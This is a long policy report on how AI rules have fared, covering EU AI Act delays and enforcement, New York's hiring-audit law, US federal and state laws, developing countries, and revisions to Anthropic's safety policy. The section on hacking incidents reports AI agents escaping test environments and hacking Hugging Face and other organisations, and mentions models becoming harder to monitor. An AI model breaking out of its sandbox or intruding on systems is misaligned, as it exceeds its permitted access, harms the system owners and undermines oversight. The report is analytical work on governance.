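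The amendment delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products by one year, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as Raposo (2026) points out in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. The new dates do not depend on when the standards appear. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension. But if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice as in 2026, unless the Commission issues its own specifications.

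Some of the changes are permanent. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI to any particular level, but they must take measures to support that understanding. A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient. Lawmakers compromised on toys and medical devices by letting the Commission switch off particular duties where a product's own safety law protects people equally well. The amendment also tightened the Act in places. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

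### The systems that escape

The sixteen-month delay to the Act's high-risk rules may exempt some systems permanently. Under Article 111, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly.

A company that launches a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027 can keep selling it indefinitely without meeting any of the high-risk duties, provided that it leaves the design broadly unchanged, while a company that launches a nearly identical tool in January 2028 must meet all of them from the start. This exemption was in the Act from the beginning, but the postponement extended it to another sixteen months of hiring, credit and insurance products. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

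This gives companies a reason to launch early. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the incentive is greatest for the riskiest systems because they carry the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected some companies to rush risky systems to market before the end of 2027. Both made these predictions in April 2026 and had no figures on actual launches.

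AI products also change often, and a big enough change brings an exempt product under the Act. This limits the benefit of launching early, but a company that discovers a serious flaw in an exempt system might patch it lightly instead of redesigning it, to keep the exemption. How often this happens will depend on what national authorities, which are still getting organised, accept as a minor change.

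### Industry's access to the Commission

Soares reports figures from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, showing that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% were with non-governmental organisations. The two lobbying monitors concluded that the amendments came from corporate wish lists. Vranken described one consultation on AI policy where only one of the 11 or 12 participants represented civil society. At another event, the organisers ran electronic polls asking which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry".

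The percentages alone do not establish regulatory capture. A law about companies' products naturally draws more companies than charities to Brussels, and a count of meetings can't show who changed which clause. The polls are stronger evidence, because officials asked the people bound by the rules which rules to drop, and few others were there to object.

The largest AI developers do not seem to have dictated the final text. It kept the rules for general-purpose models, which bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic most directly, on schedule, and it gave the AI Office stronger powers to inspect and penalise. The standards were also late regardless of what lobbyists wanted. A committee drawn mostly from industry was writing them, and many companies gained from the delay, which is a reason for suspicion but not evidence that anyone slowed the work on purpose.

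### The rules that started on time

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the material they used for training. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control over a system.

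Lawmakers added these duties late in the negotiations and left them vague. The normal standards process was too slow to fill in the details, so the EU used a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts chaired the drafting, which took nine months and involved more than a thousand people and organisations. The code came out in July 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 developers that have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that refuses is still bound by the Act and must show in some other way that it complies.

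The contrast with the high-risk rules fits the pattern of the Oakland hangar, where every extra agreement was another chance to fail. The general-purpose rules needed one code and one office, and they concern a few dozen developers. The high-risk rules need a set of standards, authorities in 27 countries, and separate judgements about a very large number of products.

The drawback of this speed is that the code leaves much to the companies. Under the code, they choose safeguards that they consider "appropriate" and justify the choice. Gardhouse and colleagues also report complaints that several leading US developers had privileged access near the end of the drafting, although their source is an article co-written by one of the three, Oueslati. In November 2026 three research and advocacy groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves.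 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check such declarations, for example on how much computing power a developer used and how its models scored in tests.

For the first year the AI Office could only ask questions and hold discussions. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to correct a fault and restrict a model's sale in the EU. The maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because foreign developers want access to the European market, the office has some leverage over them, which counts against the claim that they will simply ignore the rules.

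### How many people enforce them?

Just before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating the models had 36 staff. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, gave a slightly higher figure, telling a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The experts who led the drafting of the code had asked for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole.

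The office is growing. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that on 31 July the Commission announced 38 additional staff to monitor AI companies. Forkast reports that the office is recruiting 40 contract staff, including lawyers, paralegals and operations specialists as well as technologists, which would bring its total to about 165. Even if all of them joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people, still short of the 100 that the drafters wanted.

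Pay makes hiring harder. Gardhouse and colleagues compare base salaries for technical staff, converted to dollars:

| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates them | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, and sometimes over $724,000 |

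No public body is likely to match the companies, but the British figure shows that a government can do much better than the EU has. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two members of the AI Office moved to the British institute in 2025. The institute began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and the British government exempted it from much of the usual bureaucracy. The AI Office must follow the Commission's general hiring rules and faces pressure to balance nationalities. It also has no clear plan for getting the computing power that serious tests require, whereas the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

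How many people would be enough is uncertain. The drafters' figure of 100 was a judgement by people who wanted their code to work, but METR alone employs about 30 people and examines only part of what the AI Office must cover. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and choose where to look. Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI recommended that it concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Forty people could question five companies closely, but they could not also check the paperwork of every smaller developer.

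### The first requests

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it received them, to request information from model developers. Mätzler, who represents developers in their dealings with the office, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Virkkunen had confirmed the requests by 26 August in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The later date may come from her LinkedIn post about the requests that weekend.

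In some of the requests, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent another set, on copyright, to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. So many companies had ignored a duty that was already a year old, which suggests that the Act worked poorly before anybody could impose a fine.

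If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to reply. It can also go on to test the model or order changes. But the Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice", and Mätzler, who dealt with the AI Office during its first year, found it very cooperative.

### The hacking incidents

The office already faced a difficult case. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests.

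Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The power to fine had not yet taken effect. The Act requires advanced AI developers to report serious incidents, and although the two companies may have had other reasons to come forward, they behaved much as it intends.

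It is less clear what the Commission can do about the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the Act may not cover the Hugging Face attack, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. However, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

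The Commission followed up in the autumn, asking both companies how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected anyone in the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. According to the news report *KI-Angriffe*, Virkkunen confirmed in an interview that several Chinese companies had received binding requests too. The office is therefore willing to question developers outside the West, but it is not yet clear whether those developers will answer truthfully.

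As of early December, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. On that schedule, proceedings would begin five or six months after the first attack. This is fairly quick for a regulator that gained its powers in August, but frontier developers can release several new models in the same time.

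Any penalty will also need political backing. When the EU announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said the EU would pay "a very big price". A fine under the AI Act would almost certainly bring the same response, and the EU would have to decide how much it is willing to risk in trade or security to enforce the law.

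### Failure or repair?

Critics think the EU's own institutions could not implement the Act. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, has said that enforcement falls short of what he would like and that the Commission works too slowly for such a fast-changing technology. The New York Times report called the Act a cautionary tale, held back by delays, small budgets and fears about competitiveness. Raposo instead thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that Brussels has given itself more time without fixing this.

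The EU's official explanation rests on many of the same facts. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) state that late standards and late national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. On this account, lawmakers postponed the duties until companies had the means to meet them, without lowering the level of protection. The case for postponement is reasonable. Without standards, each company's lawyers would have had to guess what the Act required, and authorities in the 27 member states might have judged those guesses differently. Small firms would have paid the most for advice that the standards might soon have made useless.

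The claim about the level of protection is harder to accept. Someone rejected by an exempt hiring or credit system in 2029 will have less protection than under the original timetable. The delay was also partly avoidable. The EU set the deadlines itself, knew from 2023 that meeting them depended on the standards being ready, and could have written its own specifications.

EU institutions have so far failed to carry out their rules for high-risk systems, and uncooperative foreign companies had little to do with that. Foreign actors have, however, affected the politics of regulation. According to the New York Times, the Commission has yet to decide whether to regulate more strictly, partly because it fears the economic and geopolitical consequences if other countries do not follow.

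It is too early to say the same for general-purpose models. The office is small, but it has the legal powers, used them within a month, and may soon open its first cases. Touzet expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years, and the decision on OpenAI and Anthropic falls within that period. For high-risk systems, the next thing to watch is whether CEN and CENELEC deliver the standards early enough for companies to use them before December 2027.

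## How have AI rules fared in the United States and in poorer countries?

American AI rules are mostly narrower than the EU's AI Act, and they come from cities, states and the White House. Some have been in effect long enough for outsiders to measure what followed. Researchers have looked most closely at a New York City law on hiring software.

### The employer decides whether the law applies

New York City passed Local Law 144 in late 2021 and, after two delays, began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The employer must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

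The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. It relies on publicity, because applicants could avoid employers with bad results, and employers would then want fairer software.

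*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early check, in October and November 2023, in which 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might, and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

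The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because the city defined a tool narrowly. Software counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and references 20%, the score doesn't outweigh the interview, so the employer can decide that the law does not apply. Another employer that uses the same software but gives the score 50% needs an audit. Applicants can't see the weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt.

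When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may have a tool its lawyers consider exempt, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding an audit. The study's term for this uncertainty is "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law, so they can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

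Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant sue for much more. The published audits are consistent with employers hiding bad ones. Only nine of 386 ratios fell below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would score below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

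The sample leans towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. Even so, audits stayed rare. Gerchick and co-authors (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024, sixteen months after enforcement began, and found 44 reports. The law did change some behaviour, as one company said in *Null Compliance* that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

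### How the city enforced it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

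The department mostly waited for complaints, and very few came. When the auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told a caller to take the complaint to the employer. A better helpline would have a limited effect, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them wouldn't know to complain.

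The 32 companies were also an odd choice, because they came from lists, compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published an audit. The lists therefore left out employers that had posted nothing, even though those that had posted a flawed audit could be reviewed. *Null Compliance* partly blames the law, which it interprets as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller disagreed and found that the department could act on its own initiative but rarely did. The department also made little use of the city's technology office, which had agreed to help assess the tools.

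The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. But it declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the 17 that the auditors had found. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement, but the refusals suggest a smaller change, with the department handling complaints better and still seldom looking for employers that stay silent. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that a later state audit criticised the city for relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use.

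Other states have since tried different designs. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that makes it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory. Draft rules would require a notice whenever AI influences such a decision, which would close most of New York's loophole. In June 2026 the rules were still a draft, and the state had postponed the hearing on them. Connecticut's version starts in October 2027 and requires notices instead of audits. It covers tools that are a "substantial factor" in a decision, so employers will again be able to argue that their tools aren't covered.

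### Washington's rules for itself

The US government has often failed to carry out rules for its own use of AI. These should be easier to carry out, because agencies answer to the president and have no rivals to fall behind, and nobody needs to extract secrets from a company. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) listed 45 requirements in two executive orders and a statute from 2019 and 2020. In late 2022, they could verify that the government had met fewer than 40% of them. About 88% of the agencies that probably had to submit a plan for regulating AI had not done so, and roughly half had not published the required list of their AI uses.

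Lawrence and colleagues searched only public documents, so agencies may have done some of the work without announcing it. That doesn't explain the failures on the many duties whose sole purpose was to publish something. The researchers attributed the failures to a shortage of experts and committed leaders, and to vague drafting that left agencies unsure whether a duty was theirs.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 35 recommendations in December 2023 for meeting the AI requirements then in force. By July 2025 agencies had carried out four of them, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some of the delay arose because the White House budget office had not written guidance that the law required, so agencies could not write the plans that depended on it. The requirements also kept changing. A 2023 executive order gave agencies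 over 100 tasks, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. GAO still counted 94 government-wide requirements that July.

According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, the Small Business Administration published no list of its AI uses from 2021 to 2024. It posted its first in March 2026, two months late. Yet the requirement to publish these lists has gradually worked. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, up 70% in a year, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. By then Congress had written the requirement into law, and successive administrations had kept it. However, protections for the public were cut. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, point out that a 2024 memorandum required agencies to tell people about AI and let them opt out, and that its replacement in April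 2025 dropped both requirements.

The replacement did set a hard deadline. By 3 April 2026, agencies had to stop using any "high-impact" AI that lacked the required safeguards, such as testing before use, monitoring and a way to appeal. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies did. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all the required fields for 90 systems, some of which help doctors read breast exams, and withdrew four others from use. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its published list showed that the independent review was unfinished.

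Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which removed the duty. The Department of Energy did this with both of the high-impact systems it had in use, one of them Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These decisions may have been correct, since an office assistant is not an obvious target of such a rule. But an agency that can exempt itself by revising its own assessment has the same discretion as a New York employer. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published an update nor answered FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security, which uses facial recognition to identify people its agents photograph, had been working through a partial government shutdown but had also had a year's notice.

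The Pentagon's rules on responsible AI are six principles in a 2021 memo, and they were never binding. Another report titled *Artificial Intelligence*, published by GAO in October 2026, examines how the Pentagon applies them. The unit that promotes the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February, when the department had 378 uses of AI, and officials did not expect to fill the rest. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of 64 planned efforts were still incomplete in April, and that the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

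GAO also questioned officials from ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the department is rich, so a lack of money can't explain its empty posts, and its leaders have said clearly that they want speed.

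### State laws on AI developers and automated decisions

None of these rules restrains the companies that build frontier models, but two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do. A third state law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, concerned automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (Colorado) |
|---|---|---|---|
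| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination; assess each system's impact |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The attorney general |
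| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $20,000 per violation |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Due in February 2026, delayed to June 2026, replaced in May 2026 |

SB 53 defines whom it covers more clearly than New York City's hiring law does. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer can't avoid the law by describing its internal procedures differently. The compute threshold will become outdated, but for now it covers only a handful of well-known companies.

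The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million. New York's legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the governor negotiated them down by 90%. The reporting duties are also narrow. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with the EU's Act which found that SB 53 has no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

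California did not create a dedicated regulator. Its attorney general has to find lawyers and technical advisers for these cases alongside the office's other work, and the Office of Emergency Services is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. New York's new office, by contrast, will be part of a department experienced in examining banks and insurers. SB 53 has been in effect for eleven months and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect, so it is too early to judge either law by its penalties.

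Colorado's Act never took effect. The governor signed it in May 2024 but asked the legislature to change it before it started. Legislators still could not agree on the changes in August 2025, so they moved the start from February to June 2026. Gaikwad and colleagues note that legislators then replaced the Act in May 2026, a month before the new date. As with the EU's delay, companies that had put off preparing did better than those that had paid lawyers to get ready.

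State laws also face pressure from the federal government. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's law by name and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has not passed a statute that would. But the threat of lawsuits still gives legislators a reason to weaken their laws and gives companies a reason to delay complying with them.

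### What the bills in Congress would ask of a regulator

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much the regulator would have to do.

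Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Under this licensing system, the regulator would need tests, criteria and staff before making its first decision. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator under that act could begin sooner, but an official who wanted to block a model would have no agreed standard to measure it against.

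The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would depend less on what developers choose to report. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, and courts could apply that rule even if the regulator were weak. The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. That would leave little time to hire staff and write tests from scratch.

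Anthropic had been circulating its own confidential draft bill in Congress when Politico published it in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), outside evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court hearing would protect developers from badly informed officials, a protection Anthropic had reason to want after the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June. But the government would have to prove its case before the harm occurred, using evidence held mostly by the developer. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

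### Asking for rules and lobbying against them

Critics accuse AI companies of calling for regulation in public and fighting it in private. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, made this accusation in September 2026, when OpenAI's leaders were warning that development might soon move too fast to be safe. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, responded on a related issue, telling Axios that neither OpenAI nor its competitors had a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents and that he wanted one.

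The companies' positions have moved. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, but in 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Anthropic, however, endorsed SB 53 before it passed, even though the law would apply to it too.

A company can sincerely prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones, or believe that a particular audit would test the wrong things. Neither position proves bad faith, but both are easy to hold while Congress passes nothing, because the result is no rule at all. A company's general statements about regulation are therefore weak evidence of good faith. Its position on a specific bill that would burden it and could pass is stronger evidence. By that test, OpenAI's opposition to state audits counts against it, and Anthropic's record is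 mixed.

### Strategies without staff

In poorer countries the shortage can be much more basic. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) draws on the pair's years as civil servants in Bangladesh, where a new AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies and compulsory assessments of high-risk systems. Chowdhury and Das expect the country's data authority to start with about a dozen officials on loan from a ministry, most of whom have never studied machine learning.

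Rwanda approved its AI policy in April 2023 and estimated that it would cost $76.5 million over five years. It had raised $1.2 million that year, less than 2% of the total, though it may have raised more since. The office that was supposed to oversee responsible AI has not opened. Rwanda has also invested in the groundwork for AI, and the share of its people online rose from 26% in 2020 to 62% in 2024. Ghana launched an AI strategy in October 2023, but its cabinet did not approve it until February 2026.

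Indonesia's 2020 AI strategy, which runs to 2045, called for an ethics council that still does not exist. The police, meanwhile, began to use facial recognition without a law governing it. Chowdhury and Das argue that such gaps come from weak structures rather than a lack of political will. Their explanation fits Bangladesh and Rwanda better than Indonesia, because a council of experts costs little and a government that can pay for facial recognition could have set one up in six years if it had wanted to.

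Google committed $2.1 million to developing Nigeria's AI strategy, and a Google report that guided the strategy recommended that the government prefer cloud computing, which Google sells. *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić, 2026) reports interviews with 27 Nigerian lawyers and a discussion with seven more. The lawyers had little confidence that the country's institutions could oversee AI. Only 27 of about 400 people invited took part, so the group may over-represent those who were already worried. The strategy is weak regardless of their opinions, because it places no binding duty on anyone and sets no date for compliance, as Chatham House, a British research institute, has pointed out.

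Older laws have done better in the same region, as in these two cases, neither of which required an AI strategy. In 2024 Nigeria fined a large bank hundreds of thousands of dollars under its data protection act. In Kenya, the High Court suspended a national biometric identity scheme because it violated privacy rights and risked discrimination against some ethnic groups.

Most countries also face a problem that money alone would not solve, because the companies that build the leading models are in the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, ranging from the EU to Kenya and Nigeria, that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or regional leaders. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing risks, testing models, banning certain uses and reporting incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU,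 none required a developer to evaluate its model, and almost none of the bodies that test models had the power to act on what they found.

The survey covers only what the texts contain, not what happened afterwards. A government may also have good reasons to start with guidance. Four-fifths of the bodies involved had other responsibilities before general-purpose AI arrived. Schwab and colleagues treat this as a weakness because such bodies mostly supervise the companies that use AI, not those that build it. But for a country with few specialists, relying on existing bodies may also be the fastest way to get any enforcement, as the Nigerian fine suggests. Chowdhury and Das recommend something similar, with one well-funded regulator that concentrates on two or three sectors.

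### Why some rules took effect

How well AI rules work seems to depend less on wealth than on who decides whether a rule applies. New York City and the Pentagon are far richer than Nigeria, but their AI rules did little. The New York employers and the federal agencies that relabelled their systems decided for themselves whether the rules applied, usually in their own favour, while in Kenya a court decided.

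AI rules also fare better when a body with legal powers and other work already exists. Nigeria's data protection law and Kenya's courts were available when a case arose, whereas Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia all planned new AI bodies that never opened. But an existing body will enforce the law it already has. A data protection office can punish a bank for misusing customers' records but has no authority to investigate whether a new model could help somebody build a weapon.

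The consequence of missing a deadline also matters. Federal agencies had to add safeguards by April 2026 or switch the system off, and Veterans Affairs and the Department of Labor reported pausing or withdrawing systems that fell short. Homeland Security let the date pass without publishing anything, and no visible penalty followed. A strict default therefore works when an agency expects somebody to check, but much less well when the agency has powerful allies. Colorado's companies faced the opposite default, because they could do nothing and the law still went away.

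SB 53 does well on two of these points. The law itself determines which developers it covers, and the attorney general's office already exists. But the standard a developer has to meet is largely the safety framework that the developer wrote for itself.

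## Do AI companies keep their own safety promises?

The safety frameworks that SB 53 now makes developers follow began as voluntary promises. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI.

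Anthropic has revised its safety policy eight times. In February 2026 it withdrew the policy's best-known promise, which was to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough, because it thought that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. This is the clearest case so far of a company dropping a safety commitment because its rivals had not matched it.

### The promise to pause

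The original policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model's abilities called for a higher level whose safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training or delay release until they were. ASL-3, for example, is for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. Its safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model.

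This looked like a unilateral commitment, a promise to act whatever others do, and Anthropic's staff defended it as one. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy (exchange reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Hubinger also saw a substantial chance that the policy would at some point force Anthropic to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, opened a prediction market on whether it would, and by April 2026 traders put the chance at about 0%.

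### How the exception widened

The 2023 policy did let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in response to a rival, but only in an "extreme emergency". This could apply, for instance, if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, set much weaker conditions for lowering safeguards. Anthropic might lower its own if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to a danger that already existed. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest in persuading the US government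 to regulate.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | What a careless rival changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Anthropic pauses | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if the rival passes a threshold, or is about to |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic reports the risk and explains why it is going ahead | Anthropic owes the strongest safeguards only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals have them too |

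The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the company also loosened requirements for reasons unrelated to competitors. In 2024 it doubled the maximum interval between full evaluations to six months and dropped a rule requiring a sixfold safety margin. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. Hubinger had cited that promise as one of the policy's guarantees. In May 2025, two months after dropping it, Anthropic activated ASL-3 and decided that security at that level did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders.

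Anthropic gave a reason each time. For example, it found that the three-month schedule forced teams to keep running tests when they could have been improving them. The reasons may all be good, but Anthropic twice eased a requirement within weeks or months of the date it would have applied, and nobody outside the company had a say.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will carry out the plans whatever other companies do, but that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own.

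The difference is largest for AI that can automate research, including research on AI itself. In the industry column, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop well-resourced governments from stealing a model, roughly level four of five on a scale from the research institute RAND. In its own column, it promises research projects on unconventional security, detailed logs of its internal AI development, and regular alignment tests. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic had presented some of the industry recommendations as its own obligations. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards that were already running.

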